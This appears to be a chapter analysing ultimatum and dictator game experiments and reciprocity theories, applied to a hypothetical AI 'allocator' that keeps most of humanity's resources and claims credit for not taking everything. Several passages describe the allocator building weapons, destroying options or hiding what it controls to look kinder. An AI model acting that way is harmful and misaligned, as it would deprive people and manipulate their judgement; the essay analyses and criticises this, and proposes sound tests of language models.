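In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers a choice between two splits. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other varied across four games: 5/5, 2/8 in the responder's favour, 8/2 again, or 10/0, which left the responder with nothing. Accepting the 8/2 offer always gave responders the same 2, but they rejected it less often when the proposer had no kinder option. People who cared only about how much each side ended up with would have rejected it equally often in all four games.

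Similar games with more players show how large the effect can be. In 2013 and 2014, 427 students took part online as responders at the University of Hamburg, with 20 euros at stake in a typical game. About one student in ten received real money, for one game drawn at random. Each student decided whether to accept an 8/2 split in twelve games, including these four:

| What else the proposer could have chosen | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
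|---|---|
| Nothing else | 152 (36%) |
| A split that left the responder less than 2 | 137 (32%) |
| 5/5 | 245 (57%) |
| 5/5, or two other splits, one of which left the responder nothing | 214 (50%) |

Rejections fell by 4 percentage points when the only alternative was worse for the responder, a change that could easily be chance. They rose by 22 points when the only alternative was an equal split. Adding two options to the equal split, including one that left the responder nothing, lowered rejections by 7 points. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, though the other added option may have contributed to it.

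So these students gave proposers a little credit when they could have offered less, but much more blame when they could have offered more. An allocator that leaves humans 30 of their 100 units might persuade a few people by pointing out that it could have taken everything. More people would probably turn against it once they noticed that it could also have left 50, or 100.

### When dictators can take as well as give

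The option to take also changes how people divide money. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, paired students at the University of Maryland. Each student had $5, and one in each pair, the dictator, had another $5 to share or keep. In some versions the dictator could also take money from the other student.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | What the other student had at the end, on average |
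|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $6.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $5.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.52 |
| Give or take up to $5, after both had earned their money | 47 | 6% | $4.00 |

The large drop in how many dictators gave money is more surprising than the fact that some took it when they could. Someone who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when a third option appears. List suggests that people avoid giving nothing in the first version because it is the most selfish choice available, but that once they can take money, giving nothing looks restrained and they feel entitled to do it. If that is right, these dictators were using something like the allocator's argument on themselves, and the students they were paired with got less money as a result.

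Another possible explanation is that dictators who are allowed to take money conclude that all of it is theirs. Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that a taking option could reverse people's generosity, and he suspects that the generosity was partly an artefact of the experiment. If a researcher hands you money and asks how much you would like to share, you can guess what the researcher expects. Abraham and Krcal (2026) describe the effect of the taking option as large and robust across several studies.

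The version with earned money is closest to the allocator's situation, because humans didn't get their 100 units from an experimenter either. Both students spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity. The dictator earned $10 for this, and the other student earned $5. Two thirds of the dictators then left the money as it was, and 13 of the 47 took some. So earning the money protected it fairly well, even though dictators could have taken it without punishment.

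### What people consider appropriate

How someone divides money doesn't directly show what they think is right. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber had 199 people rate each possible choice in games like these, from very socially inappropriate (−1) to very socially appropriate (+1). Raters could earn a bonus by choosing the most common rating, which gave them a reason to report the shared standard instead of their own opinion.

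On a scale of appropriateness from −1 to +1, giving nothing got an average rating of −0.75 in List's basic game and −0.26 when the dictator could also have taken $1. The option to take money, even unused, made the same act seem much less objectionable. Krupka and Weber also estimated that List's dictators would give up about $2.67 to move from the bottom of the scale to the top, so an improvement of 0.49 was worth roughly 65 cents to them.

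This supports the allocator's defender, at least as a claim about how people think. But another pair of games supports the humans. In one version the dictator starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the other version both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take. The possible results are the same, so the ratings show how much the starting point matters:

| Final split (dictator/other) | Dictator starts with everything | Both start with $5 |
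|---|---|---|
| $10/$0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9/$1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8/$2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6/$4 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5/$5 | +0.87 | +0.93 |

People rate leaving someone $4 as mildly appropriate if you gave them the $4, but mildly inappropriate if you took the rest. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, found the same difference between giving and taking among 751 American adults. About half of the people who tried Krupka and Weber's matching task misunderstood it at first, but the difference appeared with all five methods the team tried and was largest when people gave their own rating.

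People therefore seem to judge an allocation against at least two baselines at once: what the other person had before and what the dictator could have done. An allocator that says it gave humans 30 units is comparing the result with what it could have done, while humans who say it took 70 are comparing it with what they had before.

The ratings also predicted how another 106 students would behave when they played the two versions for real money. Leaving aside a few who gave away more than half, 37 percent chose the equal split when both players started with $5, compared with 17 percent when the dictator started with everything. But among dictators who kept more than half, 52 percent left the other person nothing when that meant taking, compared with 40 percent when it meant not giving. The ratings in the table may explain this difference. Leaving $1 instead of nothing improves the rating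 by 0.16 when the dictator starts with everything, but by only 0.07 when the dictator has to take the money. A strong norm against taking may deter most people and still give the rest little reason to take only part of the money.

### Kindness measured from the midpoint

Economists have tried to capture these judgements in formal theories of reciprocity, which assume that people want to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. The economist Matthew Rabin proposed the first in 1993. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended it to games in which players move in turn. In both theories, how kind you are depends on what you believe you are giving someone, compared with what you could have given them:

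kindness = what you give − ½ (the most you could give + the least you could give).

Someone with only one option is neither kind nor unkind, because the three amounts are the same. Someone who chooses 1 each is kind if his alternative was to take 3 and leave the other person nothing, and unkind if his alternative was to give the other person 3 and keep nothing.

Under this formula, anyone could look generous by having a destructive option and not using it. *Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) illustrates the problem with a "murder/suicide" option. Suppose you can give someone either 3 or 1. The midpoint is 2, so giving 1 is unkind by 1. Now suppose you could also blow up both of you, which would leave each of you with −100. The midpoint drops to −48.5, and giving 1 counts as kind by 49.5.

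They close the loophole by ignoring wasteful options when they work out the least you could give. Roughly, an option is wasteful if you had another that would leave neither of you worse off, whatever the other person did, and would sometimes leave at least one of you better off.

Taking everything from humans is not usually wasteful in this sense. If the allocator takes all 100 units, any other division would be better for humans but worse for the allocator, so total seizure still counts as the least it could give. The theory also counts the most it could give, so it sets the standard at 50, the midpoint between 0 and 100. Leaving humans 30 units is therefore unkind by 20, even though the allocator could have taken everything.

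Total seizure does become wasteful if it destroys enough. If humans would fight back and leave the allocator with only 50 units, keeping 70 and leaving 30 is better for both sides. If the allocator's remaining options leave humans between 30 and 100, the midpoint is 65, so leaving 30 is unkind by 35. The same goes for the patient system in Thompson's model, which gains more by taxing humans than by ruining them, so it can't improve its reputation by declining to ruin them.

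In the 2018 paper, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger tighten the rule to fix a flaw that other economists had found. They now ignore any option that is worse for the agent than another it had, regardless of the effect on anyone else. In a simple division that nobody can resist, the least the agent could have given is therefore what others would get under its most profitable option. Taking everything counts only if it would have been that option.

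### Getting stronger to look kinder

The rule about waste doesn't stop an allocator from improving its score by becoming more powerful. Suppose humans can defend 60 of their units, so the allocator can leave them anything from 60 to 100. The midpoint is 80, so leaving 60 counts as unkind by 20. The allocator then builds weapons that would let it take everything at a profit. It can now leave them anything from 0 to 100, so the midpoint falls to 50 and leaving the same 60 units counts as kind by 10.

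The AI system could also remove its more generous options. If it used up 70 of the humans' units before deciding on their share, it could then leave them anywhere from 0 to 30. The midpoint would be 15, so leaving 30 would count as kind by 15 units.

We can deal with the second trick by starting the analysis earlier, when the allocator could still have left humans all 100 units. This doesn't help with the weapons, because building them and taking everything was an option for the allocator from the beginning. The formula depends on what an agent *could* have done rather than what it *would* have done, so the more an agent is able to take, the better its restraint looks.

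*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) avoids this by considering both how unequal the result is and whether the allocator intended it. If the allocator keeps 70 units and leaves 30, humans are 40 behind. If it could have given them more without falling behind them itself, the theory treats the inequality as fully intended and scores it at −40. The power to take everything makes no difference to this score. If no option would have given humans more, the score shrinks towards zero, by an amount that depends on how much the person judging it minds inequality itself. But an allocator that keeps more than it leaves never counts as kind.

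In the games with two options, the Hamburg results fit Falk and Fischbacher's theory better than Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula counts an 8/2 split as kind when the only alternative is worse for the responder, so nobody should have rejected it, but 32 percent did. Falk and Fischbacher's theory predicts the same rejection rate as when there is no alternative, which was 36 percent. Their theory fits less well when there are more options. It implies that adding further splits to 8/2 and 5/5 should change nothing, but rejections fell from 57 to 50 percent.

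Dhaene and Bouckaert's *Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* (2010) is more favourable to Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory. It tested the theory in two games by recording players' beliefs about each other as well as their choices. The players who moved second behaved much as the theory predicts. About 80 percent of those who moved first did too, counting those who simply maximised their own money, and nearly all the rest were kinder than the theory allows. Neither theory seems to describe everyone, and some people may well give more weight than others to what an allocator could have taken.

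### Accepting a bad offer

If most humans accepted 30 units and said the allocator had been reasonable, its defender might take this as proof that it did them no harm.

The ultimatum game shows how little acceptance proves. In Hamburg, 43 percent of responders accepted 8/2 even though the proposer could have chosen 5/5. Some may have thought it fair, but others probably just preferred 2 to nothing. Rejecting an offer is better evidence, because the responder pays for it. In these games the price was a few euros at most. Humans who would starve if they refused would have to accept almost anything, however unfair they thought it was. (As with Nash's bargaining solution, the terms people agree to needn't be fair.)

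People's ratings don't measure harm either. In another game that Krupka and Weber studied, dictators could divide $10 or leave with all of it, in which case the other person never learned there had been anything to share. Leaving got an average rating of −0.07, while staying and giving nothing got about −0.8, even though the other person received nothing in either case. When researchers gave actual dictators the option to leave, the average amount they shared fell by about half. An allocator that kept humans from knowing what it controlled might get equally lenient ratings without making humans any better off.

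Ratings can still be useful evidence. People are less likely to cooperate with a division they resent, and a widely shared sense of unfairness is some reason to look for a wrong. But the rating of the same act can rise from −0.75 to −0.26 because of an option nobody used, so an allocator could gain some approval just by reminding people of its strength.

In all these games the researchers chose the options, so nobody could blame a proposer or dictator for having a terrible one. An AI system, however, may have created its own power to take everything. An experiment could test whether this matters by letting proposers pay a small fee to add a 10/0 option before they offer 8/2. Responders would see whether the proposer had bought the option or the researcher had supplied it. If they rejected 8/2 more often when the proposer had bought it, that would suggest that people give less weight to an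 alternative the allocator created. If they didn't, the AI system's argument would persuade people more than it should.

### Giving the same games to language models

Researchers can also have language models play as dictators, proposers and responders. If a model splits the money equally, that is weak evidence of how it would act with real power. These games are among the best known in economics, so a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of them, including what people usually do and which choices readers admire. The money is also worth nothing to the model unless the test gives it a way to use it.

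Researchers could learn more by comparing a model's answers across versions of a task than from any single answer. They could ask it to divide computing time between its own task and someone else's, first when it can only give and then when it can also take. If it gave less in the second version, as the Maryland students did, it would be treating the power to take as a justification for sharing less. Researchers could then tell it that the other user had earned their computing time, or that the model had created the taking option itself, and see whether either fact changed its answer.

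Having a model play responder as well as proposer would also test whether it uses the same baseline for what it receives and what it gives. A model might reject an 8/2 split when the proposer could have offered 5/5, but defend the same split when it was the proposer. That inconsistency would be a warning sign even in a game with no real stakes.
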